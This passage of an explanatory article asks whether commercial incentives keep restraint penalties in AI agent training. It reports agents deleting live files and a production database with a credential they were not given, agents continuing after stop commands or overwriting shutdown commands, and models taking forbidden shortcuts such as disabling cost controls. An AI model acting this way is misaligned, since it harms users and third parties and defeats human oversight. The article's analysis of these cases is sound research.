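# Commercial incentives and the survival of restraint penalties in AI agent training

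## Background: penalties in the training of AI agents

Developers train AI agents partly by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty is a term that lowers the score for something other than failing at the task. Some penalties discourage heavy use of computation, which costs money. Others discourage causing damage that the task did not require, going beyond what the user authorised, or carrying on after being told to stop. All of these penalties restrain the agent, but they benefit different people, and a company can reconsider whether each one is worth keeping whenever it trains a new model.

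### How an agent learns from outcomes

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans towards a goal, works through tasks of several uncertain steps, and acts on its surroundings (by creating files or using websites, for example) with little or no human oversight. Most current agents are built around a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers connect the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a computer's command line, using code called "scaffolding". With these tools an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on what it wrote. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hacks websites on its own.

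A programmer whose laptop disk is nearly full might ask a coding agent to free 50 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders, reads the result, deletes something, checks the free space and repeats the process. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes this loop formally. At each turn the model writes a thought and an action, the tool returns an observation, and the run ends when the model chooses a special "finish" action.

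An AI agent's model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and each takes another round of calculation on hardware that somebody has to buy and power. Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference cost grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. Recent progress has raised this cost because developers found that models solve harder problems when they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that such models need more computation at the time of use. Agents add to the cost because the model must also read the results of its actions, such as folder listings and error messages.

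The training method is reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. An agent often receives this feedback only at the end of a task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the agent's reward as a task score on completion, optional smaller scores for progress, and zero for every other step. A typical task score for a programming agent is whether its code passes a set of automatic tests. For the laptop task, the score could be 1 if the disk ends up with 50 more gigabytes free and 0 otherwise. Training is outcome-based when only the result earns a reward.

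When a run receives a single score at the end, the algorithm has to spread that score over all the actions that came before. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as a separate action, so a long run contains many thousands of actions but only one score. REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for this problem, crudely makes all the actions in a high-scoring run more probable and all those in a low-scoring run less probable. If the laptop agent deleted the user's photographs on the way to its 50 gigabytes and the run scored well, the deletion becomes more probable too.

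### What the task score leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the same difficulty with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in the way. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because even a tiny advantage on the task outweighs damage that carries no penalty. Leaving the vase out of the reward effectively sets its value to zero, even though the designer never decided it was worthless, and designers can't list in advance everything a robot might damage.

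Agents have already had accidents of this general kind. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, that an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude had wiped a programmer's home directory. The agent was testing a script meant to prevent dangerous deletions, and the clean-up step after the test reused the variable that held the dangerous location. A month later TechRadar, in *'I broke something'*, relayed a Reddit user's account of an agent that was told to work only on copies but followed folder links out of the test copy and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Both look like simple mistakes, and it is unclear whether the training reward contributed to either.

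Outcome training might also teach an agent to gather resources and avoid being stopped, since both help with most tasks. A run succeeds more often with more storage, credentials or time, and scores zero if somebody halts it halfway. If such runs occur in training, the algorithm strengthens whatever the agent did to get the extra access or keep going, regardless of the task. If no training run contains a stop request, the outcome score does not directly encourage or discourage resisting one. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to establish a formal version, on which most reward functions, in a defined sense, favour keeping options open, and an agent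 that is switched off has no options.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the inference that agents will pursue whatever would help them achieve their goals. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but very few of them rob banks, because they care about other things too. He adds that language models, unlike the simple game-playing systems in the standard examples, show a good deal of moral understanding. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related argument about agents that resist being switched off: getting from "self-preservation is useful" to a catastrophe requires strong further premises. These are good objections to the claim that agents will seize control of the world, but justifying a penalty on a coding agent requires only that the agent sometimes takes an access right it should not have,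 or finishes a job after the user has called it off.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often ten current models took a shortcut instead of following an official procedure. The models did seven computer tasks of the kind a remote office worker might get, and the rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of each task. One shortcut was to take cloud credits from another team without approval; another was to disable the cost control that was about to end a training run. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. When the experimenters blocked the official route, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. This fits the worry about outcome training, since shortcuts became more common when success depended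 on them. But telling the models that success was critical made no comparable difference, and the design cannot show that training on outcomes was the cause.

The evidence on whether agents stop when told to is weaker. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI "scheming", describes an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point to later analysis that attributes much of the behaviour in such experiments to ambiguous instructions. At least one case comes from ordinary use. In February 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, an assistant called OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher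 at Meta, and continued despite her commands to stop.

### The penalised reward

Researchers proposed penalties as a counterweight. Amodei and colleagues suggested one on "change to the environment", or else a limited budget of such change, so that the robot would still move the box but would prefer a route that disturbs little. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, discusses the related idea of discouraging irreversible actions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the form that most of these proposals share: the reward the designer specified, minus a weight times the distance between the world as it is and the world as some safe default would have left it. Nothing limits the formula to one such term. With three, it reads

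$$R = S - \lambda_C\,C - \lambda_I\,I - \lambda_A\,A$$

Here $S$ is the task score, $C$ the compute used, $I$ the side effects that the task did not require, and $A$ the extent to which the agent exceeded its authorisation. The developer chooses each weight $\lambda$, which is the amount of score it will give up to avoid one more unit of the penalised quantity. Setting a weight to zero removes that penalty.

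The compute term is a token penalty, whether it counts tokens, tool calls or processor time, and it trains compute frugality. The side-effect term is an impact penalty. The authorisation term covers two habits. Permission restraint means keeping to the actions and systems that the user has authorised, and asking when that is unclear. Interruption restraint means accepting a pause, a correction or a shutdown without working around it. Both habits belong to one term because a stop request withdraws the authorisation to continue.

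In the laptop example, suppose the agent earns 1 point for freeing the 50 gigabytes. It loses 0.002 points per thousand tokens, 0.02 per gigabyte of irreplaceable files destroyed, and 1.5 for each breach of authorisation. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the agent does | Tokens | Task score | With token penalty | With all three penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects folders, asks about a doubtful one, deletes only caches | 60,000 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
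| Deletes a whole project folder it may write to, 40 GB of it without backup | 5,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Deletes only caches; the user says stop halfway; the agent finishes anyway | 50,000 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Deletes only caches; the user says stop halfway; the agent stops | 25,000 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The agent that asks first, the agent that destroys 40 gigabytes of work and the agent that ignores the user all get the same task score. The token penalty then puts the destructive agent first, because looking and asking use up tokens in this example. The impact penalty puts the careful agent first instead. Obeying the stop request is harder to encourage, because it leaves the task unfinished. An agent that obeys scores −0.05 when it could have scored 0.90 by continuing, so the authorisation weight must exceed 0.95 for stopping to score higher.

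Published rewards for agents contain parts of this formula, and the compute term is the easiest to find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward has five components, including one penalty for tool calls and turns and another for near-duplicate searches. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) lets an agent make six tool calls on a task that needs four before its efficiency penalty applies. This penalty improved the agent's work as well as shortening it. The paper reports that removing it lowered scores by about nine points across three benchmarks.

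Terms for damage or authorisation are less common in these examples. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents on Atlassian's workplace software and penalises behaviour that would be "costly or destructive" against a real system. This includes duplicate records, which are a side effect in the ordinary sense, but also malformed requests and calls beyond a budget. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) comes closest to the whole formula. A judge compares complete runs and awards up to three points for safe conduct, favouring early refusals over late aborts, while a turn of 800 tokens, twice the length allowed without penalty, loses one point. The safety term is a bonus, but it differs from a penalty for unsafe conduct only by a constant.

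These are all research systems. On commercial systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard the most advanced models. Outsiders mostly have to infer which of the three terms a company uses, and at what weight, from how its models behave and what the company chooses to disclose.

### Two senses of durability

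Suppose a company trained the laptop agent with an impact penalty, and the agent learned to look for a backup before deleting anything. A year later the company trains a successor. Because checking for backups slows the agent down on tests whose results customers compare, the company sets the penalty's weight, $\lambda_I$, to zero. The successor never learns to check for backups, though the old model still does. Such revisions are normal practice. Lindner and colleagues describe designers going through several iterations of a reward to improve performance and reduce side effects, and an iteration can remove a term as easily as add one.

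The agent can also lose the habit even if the company keeps the penalty. If a customer trains the finished model further on the customer's own clean-up jobs and rewards only speed, the agent may eventually stop checking for backups. Training after release is common, since developers themselves keep fine-tuning models to bring them up to date. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that safeguards are easier to remove when a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download.

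From here on, durability means only whether a penalty stays in a company's training recipe from one model to the next. That depends on what the penalty costs and on who would notice if it were gone. Whether a learned habit survives further training is a separate technical question, which a good deal of research addresses. Before training its next model, a developer can go through the reward line by line, put a price on each of $\lambda_C$, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_A$, and decide which to keep.

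## The case that restraint lasts only where it saves the developer money

When a developer reviews which penalties to keep, defenders of the token penalty can point to a smaller computing bill, while defenders of the impact penalty have to point to accidents that did not happen, many of which would have hurt people outside the company. A sceptic can therefore predict that only the penalties that save the developer money will survive from one model to the next.

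### The argument

Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole, although most of its parts are familiar from economics and from writing on AI safety. Its strongest form has five premises:

1. The developer chooses the training reward, including the weight of every penalty.
2. The developer reconsiders each penalty whenever it trains a new model.
3. A token penalty returns money to the developer, because the trained model costs less to run.
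4. The impact and authorisation penalties cost the developer completed tasks, while most of their benefit goes to other people.
5. At each review the developer keeps the penalties that make it money, and weakens or removes the ones that lose it money.

If all five are true, then after enough new models only the token penalty will be left.

A few decisions that each look reasonable at the time can nearly eliminate an impact penalty, without anyone at the company being reckless. Suppose a team finds that its agent completes 2% fewer tasks with the penalty than without it. The team halves the penalty's weight, the agent completes more tasks, and no accident follows. The team that trains the next model faces the same comparison and halves the weight again.

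Testing also makes the performance lost to the penalty easier to see than the benefit. In a test of 10,000 tasks, a 2% loss appears as 200 unfinished tasks. If the penalty prevents one serious accident per million tasks, the same test run without it has only about a 1% chance of including such an accident. The developer could therefore remove the penalty and see only improvement in its usual tests.

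The claim that the benefit goes to other people comes from the economics of product safety, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies to AI. Economists in that field generally accept that markets give companies a reason to make safe products. That reason weakens when customers can't tell how safe a product is, or when their losses don't lead to comparable losses for the company through revenue, reputation, fines or lawsuits. The borne share is the fraction of an agent's harm that the developer bears through lost sales, lower prices, damages or fines. It is probably lowest for third-party harm, which falls on people or organisations other than the developer and its customer. For example, a faulty self-driving car may hit a pedestrian who had no say in buying it.

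The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms from AI fall on third parties. When people use a system to make fake intimate images, for example, the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. Lawsuits are also uncertain, because it is hard to link a harm to a particular design choice and because the model's developer shares responsibility with the application's builder, deployer and user. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically derives a similar shortfall in safety investment for a company that supplies its model to other businesses.

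Competition makes it harder for a developer to absorb the cost out of goodwill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The 2025 edition compares AI developers with early airlines, which had high fixed costs and thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low. It also says there is little evidence on whether AI developers underinvest in safety, so this part of the argument rests mostly on theory and evidence from other industries. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that safety research within companies will always struggle to compete with projects that more obviously make money.

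### A break-even rule

All of this says that the developer's incentive is too weak, but not how weak it has to be before a penalty disappears. That depends on the amounts involved. Measured per task, a penalty pays for itself if

$$G + bH > L$$

Here $G$ is the inference cost saved, $H$ is the expected harm avoided (the size of the harm times its probability), $b$ is the borne share, and $L$ is the value of the completed tasks the developer loses because of the penalty.

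Suppose, using invented figures, that an average task uses $0.40 of inference and a completed task is worth $2. A token penalty that cuts inference by 30% saves $0.12 per task. If the agent fails an extra 0.5% of tasks because it thinks too briefly, the developer loses an average of $0.01 per task. The developer still comes out $0.11 ahead per task, regardless of the borne share.

Suppose an impact penalty prevents one $50,000 accident per million tasks, which saves $0.05 per task. The penalty also makes the agent more cautious, so it fails an extra 2% of tasks, which costs $0.04 when averaged over all tasks.

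| Dollars per task (invented) | Token penalty | Impact penalty, borne share 10% | Impact penalty, borne share 80% | Impact penalty, borne share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference saved | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm avoided × borne share | 0 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Value of tasks lost | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Developer's gain | +0.11 | −0.035 | 0 | +0.01 |

The impact penalty prevents five cents of harm per task and costs four cents in lost work, so it is worth keeping if one counts everybody's losses. But a developer that bears only 10% of the harm loses $0.035 per task by keeping the penalty, or $35,000 over a million tasks. The developer breaks even only if it bears 80% of the harm. Below that share, a developer that considers only its own finances will drop the penalty.

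The result depends heavily on the share of tasks lost to the penalty. If that share falls from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even share of harm falls from 80% to 8%, and a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would keep the penalty. The break-even share is also 8% if the loss stays at 2% but the penalty prevents one accident per 100,000 tasks. If it prevents only one per two million, the harm avoided is worth $0.025, which is less than the work lost, and even a developer that paid for all the damage would be sensible to drop the penalty. The disappearance of a penalty therefore doesn't prove that a company has pushed costs onto others, because the work lost may have been worth more than the harm prevented.

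The example leaves out two complications that have opposite effects. It charges the developer the full $2 for every failed task, but a customer on a monthly subscription may keep paying despite a few failures. If the developer loses only half that amount, the break-even share drops to 40%. A careful agent may also use more inference, as it did in the laptop example. If this raises the inference cost by 10%, the penalty costs eight cents per task rather than four, and it would not save the developer money even at a borne share of 100%.

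### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety usually call these costs the alignment tax. The LessWrong forum's entry on the term defines it as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with making sure a system is aligned (roughly, that it acts as intended), compared with building an unaligned one. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version. If the tax is as high as possible, aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

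In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, separated the performance tax, the amount by which an aligned model does worse than an unaligned one, from the cost of developing the aligned model and the delay to its release. The performance tax matters most for a penalty that is already in the training recipe, because the developer has already built it. Leike proposed measuring this tax by the extra inference compute that the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to attempt every task twice and submit the better attempt, the tax is 100%. He thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since businesses that rent a model over the internet can easily switch to another.

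The developer in the invented example could reduce the tax by retrying failed tasks, if the extra 2% of failures are bad luck and a second attempt completes those tasks. The retries would cost 2% of $0.40, or $0.008 per task, instead of $0.04, and the break-even share would fall to 16%. But retrying doesn't help when the only way to finish a task is one the agent should not take. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues created this situation by blocking the official route in their office tasks. An agent that respects the rules there will fail however many times it tries, and a customer who wanted the job done will see a less capable product.

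Leike's own examples show that the tax can be positive or negative. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the two rivals became more widely used, though he warns that this is only a correlation. The tax was negative for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. A company has good reason to keep using training that improves its product this much. The sceptic's argument therefore predicts the end only of safety training that makes the product less useful to whoever is paying.

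Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured the tax on a different method. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. This cut the rate at which the models chose the misaligned option in test questions from 45% to 9%. After further training to turn the models into assistants, their average score on seven general benchmarks was two to four percentage points below the 49% of an otherwise similar model. The researchers call this a minimal tax and say that developers are more likely to adopt techniques whose tax is low. A company might be more concerned, because a four-point drop from 49% is about 8% of the model's score, not far from the 10% that worried Leike, although he was counting compute. Some of the difference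 may also be due to chance, since the training runs were too expensive to repeat. The result gives only a rough idea of the tax from an impact penalty, because the method changes what the model reads rather than how training scores its actions.

### What companies choose to research

Outsiders can count the safety research a company publishes, though they can't watch it revise its reward. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024, according to their approach to safety. They then considered how each approach might benefit a company by improving its reputation, helping it meet regulations or making its products more useful. They left out the companies' stated values, partly because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research, and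 partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow.

Work on human feedback, the kind of training behind InstructGPT, was the largest group, with 39% of the papers. It fits the sceptic's argument well because its main benefit to a company is a more helpful product. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal calculations, was second with 24% and fits less well. Delaney and colleagues found that its economic benefits were indirect and its appeal to most customers was weak. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and they suggested that the company's particular history and values might explain its interest in the field.

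Three papers covered "power-seeking tendencies", the topic closest to impact and authorisation penalties. The term means a system's tendency to gather resources or influence that its task does not require. Delaney and colleagues give nearly the same reason as the fourth premise, that preventing an agent from acquiring power rules out some ways of reaching its goals, which could make it much less capable and less valuable. Someone who wants an agent to manage a supply chain wants it to make complex plans and pursue them persistently, and power-seeking draws on the same abilities.

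Their forecasts were more mixed than the sceptic's. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting three areas:

- small models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them
- the risks of many AI systems interacting
- "safety by design", which looks for fundamentally safer ways of building AI

But they expected somewhat more research on power-seeking, because companies would have a more immediate reason to work on it once their systems began to seek power. Something like this has since happened. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Such a public incident makes restraint more valuable to the developer, at least for a while.

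No later study appears to have repeated the count with the same categories. The nearest, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published up to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. Strauss and colleagues blame business incentives, but the figure for the universities was only 6%, so something other than profit must also keep researchers away from these topics. They describe one such obstacle themselves, which is that outsiders have little access to data on how people use the models. Their results also do little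 to support the sceptic on penalties, because training an agent to be careful is part of the alignment work before release on which companies are concentrating.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers the whole field, not just companies. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Delaney and colleagues had counted this work as safety by design, so the decline fits their forecast, but the cause may not be commercial. They mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had long championed the approach, moved away from it because it doubted the work would produce results in time.

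Published papers are an imperfect guide because a company may keep its most profitable safety work secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a company might do this to gain a reputation as the only safe supplier, to keep its models more useful than those of rivals, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. The counts may therefore miss much of the profitable safety work. They also cover research topics rather than the terms of a reward, and a company could penalise destructive actions in training without writing a paper about it.

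Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, has made comments that partly support the sceptic. In the discussion under the forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy*, he said he was sympathetic to the view that commercial incentives drive a large part of the safety work at AI companies, and that this part does very little to reduce the risk of AI taking over. But he guessed that directly commercial reasons account for less than half of the work of staff who say they are focused on preventing a takeover. He thought companies also fund such work to satisfy employees and potential recruits who care about safety, to improve their public image and to reduce the burden of regulation. This was an informal judgement, based partly on personal experience.

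### Where the argument could fail

The first premise is true almost by definition, since whoever trains the model sets the reward, though a law or contract could limit that choice. The other premises are claims about how companies behave and what penalties cost, and any of them could be false.

Outsiders know very little about whether developers reconsider each penalty for each new model. To find out what a penalty costs, a developer has to train a comparable model without it. This is expensive even for small models. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for each training run. Testing the removal of one term from the reward need not mean repeating all of training, but a team with a deadline may still prefer to copy what worked last time. A penalty could then last for years because nobody checked whether it was worth keeping. That inertia does little to protect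 the penalty once customers complain that the agent refuses to finish their jobs.

How much a developer gains from a token penalty depends on how it charges customers. With a fixed subscription, the developer keeps whatever it saves on inference. If customers pay by the token, shorter outputs can also reduce its revenue.

The claim that developers keep only what makes them money is also doubtful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that values both safety and usefulness and trades some of one for more of the other. Such a developer might keep the impact penalty in the invented example and accept the loss of $0.035 per task. The piece treats lost usefulness as an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but says that other factors may matter more in total. The sceptic can answer that a company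 accepts such losses most easily when it is well ahead of its competitors, and that it may drop a penalty that depends on goodwill after any change of leadership or bad quarter.

Even a developer that cares only about money may think beyond the next release. A participant in the discussion of *a rocket interpretability analogy* points out that companies such as Amazon respond strongly to incentives and still make investments that take years to pay off. If removing a penalty would lead researchers to resign, the developer should count the cost of replacing them, along with any fines or failed audits it expects. The break-even rule can include all of these as a higher borne share, but it then becomes harder to test, because almost any decision to keep a penalty can be explained afterwards by some expected benefit. To avoid this, the sceptic has to specify in advance which payers count, namely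 those who gain money from a restraint, or lose money without it, and can make the developer gain or lose money as a result.

The fourth premise contains two claims, and the argument needs both. The first is that restraint noticeably reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. In the invented example, the difference between losing 2% of tasks and losing 0.2% decided whether the penalty survived, and only measurements on real agents can show which figure is more realistic. The second is that most of the benefit goes to people who can't make the developer lose money. This is plausible when an agent breaks into another company's systems, but much less plausible for the everyday accidents with coding agents that reached the press in 2026. The wiped home directory and the deleted live files belonged to the people using the agents, who could complain, cancel their subscriptions or buy from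 someone else.

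## The case that customers pay for restraint

Customers who lose files to an agent have good reason to pay more for one that would have left the files alone. If they do, an impact penalty earns the developer money, as a token penalty can, and the sceptic's fourth premise is false for this kind of harm. Holders of this view think restraint is part of what a business is buying, much as a removal firm's customers pay for unbroken furniture as well as a quick move. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on companies being generous.

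### Restraint as something to sell

Some writers on AI safety use "alignment windfall" to mean the opposite of an alignment tax, an investment that a company expects to help align advanced AI and to leave the company better off within three to twelve months. Others use "negative alignment tax" to mean that alignment work makes a system more reliable and easier to control, and therefore more valuable to its users. InstructGPT, Leike's example of a negative tax, fits both descriptions.

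Such gains could build on each other. A company that sells reliable agents grows, hires more people who can make them reliable, and encourages investors to fund similar companies. Restraint would then strengthen over time, whereas the sceptic expects developers to weaken it with each new model. But companies can only pursue the windfalls they know about, and start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead. Proponents therefore want researchers to find alignment work that customers will pay for, and to publicise it.

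Restraint could be worth a lot to a customer because it can replace supervision. A business that doesn't trust an agent with its live data has to pay somebody to watch it. A person on $40 an hour who spends three minutes checking each run costs $2 a run, which was the whole value of a completed task in the earlier break-even example. An agent that fails slightly more often but needs no watching would be much better value.

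However, even proponents of windfalls have listed the avoidance of power-seeking as a tax, for much the same reason that Delaney and colleagues gave. Whether customers will pay for a restraint depends on what it stops the agent from doing and whom that action would have harmed.

### A supplier that pays for no accidents

Even a developer that never pays for an accident can profit from preventing one, according to the model that Tsoy constructs. A single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't. In words, the two profit equations are

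$$\text{Provider's profit} = \text{access fees} - \text{inference costs} - \text{provider's safety spending}$$

$$\text{Firm's profit} = \text{sales} - \text{production costs} - \text{accident costs} - \text{access fee} - \text{firm's safety spending}$$

Accident costs appear only in the second equation. The access fee appears in both, so it is the route by which a firm's accidents can affect the provider's income. The companies make their decisions in four stages:

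1. The provider enters the market and chooses how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy solves the stages in reverse, because a provider at the first stage anticipates what the firms will do later. At the third stage, a firm keeps adding safety training until another dollar of it would save less than a dollar in accident costs. The provider's earlier training counts towards that level, though the provider's data suits each firm's business less well than the firm's own data.

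Suppose, with invented figures, that five firms each want a safety level of 100, and that each unit they add costs them $1,000. If the provider's training raises the model from 40 to 70, each firm has to add only 30 units instead of 60, which saves it $30,000. The finished products are no safer, but the model is now worth $30,000 more to each firm, so the provider can bargain for a higher fee. With equal bargaining power, it collects half of the total saving of $150,000, which is $75,000. If the extra training cost $60,000, the provider makes a profit of $15,000, even if it pays nothing for accidents.

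The same arithmetic explains why the provider may invest too little. If the training cost $100,000, the provider would lose $25,000 by doing it, even though the provider and the firms together would be $50,000 better off. The firms as a group would be willing to cover that loss, but each negotiates its fee separately, and those negotiations don't produce the extra payment.

The provider's share also depends on how it charges. In Tsoy's model, a subscription covers the cost of inference plus a fixed sum, whereas a token-based fee rises with use. A token-based fee makes every extra sale more expensive for the firm, which then produces less and loses ground to its rivals. Each dollar of token fees therefore costs the firm more than a dollar, so it concedes less when it bargains. If the five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the provider's $75,000 shrinks to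 about $53,000 under a token-based fee, which is less than the $60,000 cost of training. Tsoy concludes that subscriptions give the provider both higher profits and more reason to invest in safety.

Competing firms tend to make the opposite mistake, spending more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, but part of its extra profit comes from customers it takes from other agencies, which doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. With the same five firms, if doubling the training halves the avoidable accident costs, each firm aims for nearly twice the level of training that would maximise combined profits.

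Overinvestment here doesn't mean that the products are safer than the public would want. Tsoy also compares the firms' spending with a broader measure that includes what consumers gain from the products, but this measure omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix, where it can raise or lower the best level of safety spending. It can lower that level because safer models are cheaper for firms to use, so firms may use them more and cause more accidents.

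Another appendix considers a regulator moving part of the firms' existing accident costs to the provider. Safety doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost back in higher fees. In this model, safety therefore depends on how much of the harm falls on the provider and its customers together, and the developer's own legal bill matters less than the sceptic supposes.

An impact penalty may even fare better than Tsoy's safety training. The provider pays the full cost of that training but shares the savings, whereas much of a penalty's cost is unfinished work, which also affects customers. In the break-even example, the penalty prevented five cents of harm per task but lost four cents of work. Customers who bore both effects would value the restrained agent at one cent more per task, and a developer that captured any of that cent would have a reason to keep the penalty.

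### What the model leaves out

That conclusion requires customers to notice both amounts. Before they negotiate, the firms in Tsoy's model know how much safety training the provider has done. A travel agency might learn something similar by asking a chatbot a few thousand questions, but it would struggle to detect rare accidents, as a developer does when running ordinary tests. Once agents are in use, the developer is better placed than a single customer to see these accidents. If its agents perform ten million tasks a day, it can expect to learn of about ten one-in-a-million accidents daily, provided customers report them.

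The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful. Tsoy reasons that the firms already aim for the balance of safety and usefulness that costs them least, and that extra data only helps them get closer to it. This may be reasonable for teaching a chatbot not to give legal advice, but for agents it assumes away the sceptic's main objection, that restraint leaves fewer tasks completed.

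Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and bad advice, whose frequency falls predictably as training data grows, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Applying the model to an agent that deletes a database extends it beyond those errors. The results also come from algebra rather than data on what customers pay.

Tsoy argues that having several providers wouldn't change investment in safety if switching between them is difficult. A firm with a second supplier would pay lower fees, but extra safety would still raise those fees by the same amount. If switching is easy, providers cut their prices until they earn nothing from serving the firms, and Tsoy expects them to leave until one remains. Easy switching was also Leike's reason for worrying about the alignment tax.

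### The PocketOS deletion

An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how widely a customer's loss can spread. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent deleted the data on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and stored its data with the cloud company Railway.

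The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. When a login credential didn't match, the agent looked for another, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the backups on the same volume appeared to have gone too.

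The deletion was a failure of permission restraint as well as an expensive side effect. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This "confession", which got a lot of press attention, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything.

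The harm spread beyond PocketOS. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of their bookings. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. For Anthropic, these businesses' losses were third-party harm, because the accident could hurt them even if they had no dealings with Anthropic.

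Crane blamed Cursor because its advertised safeguards hadn't worked, and Railway because of its unrestricted credentials, the missing confirmation step and the location of the backups. He said he would write separately about the model's responsibility and that he had contacted lawyers. Many people online blamed Crane instead, judging by the headline of a French report, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). The model's developer was not the main target, and a customer who can blame so many parties has trouble deciding which supplier to punish.

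### Who changed what afterwards

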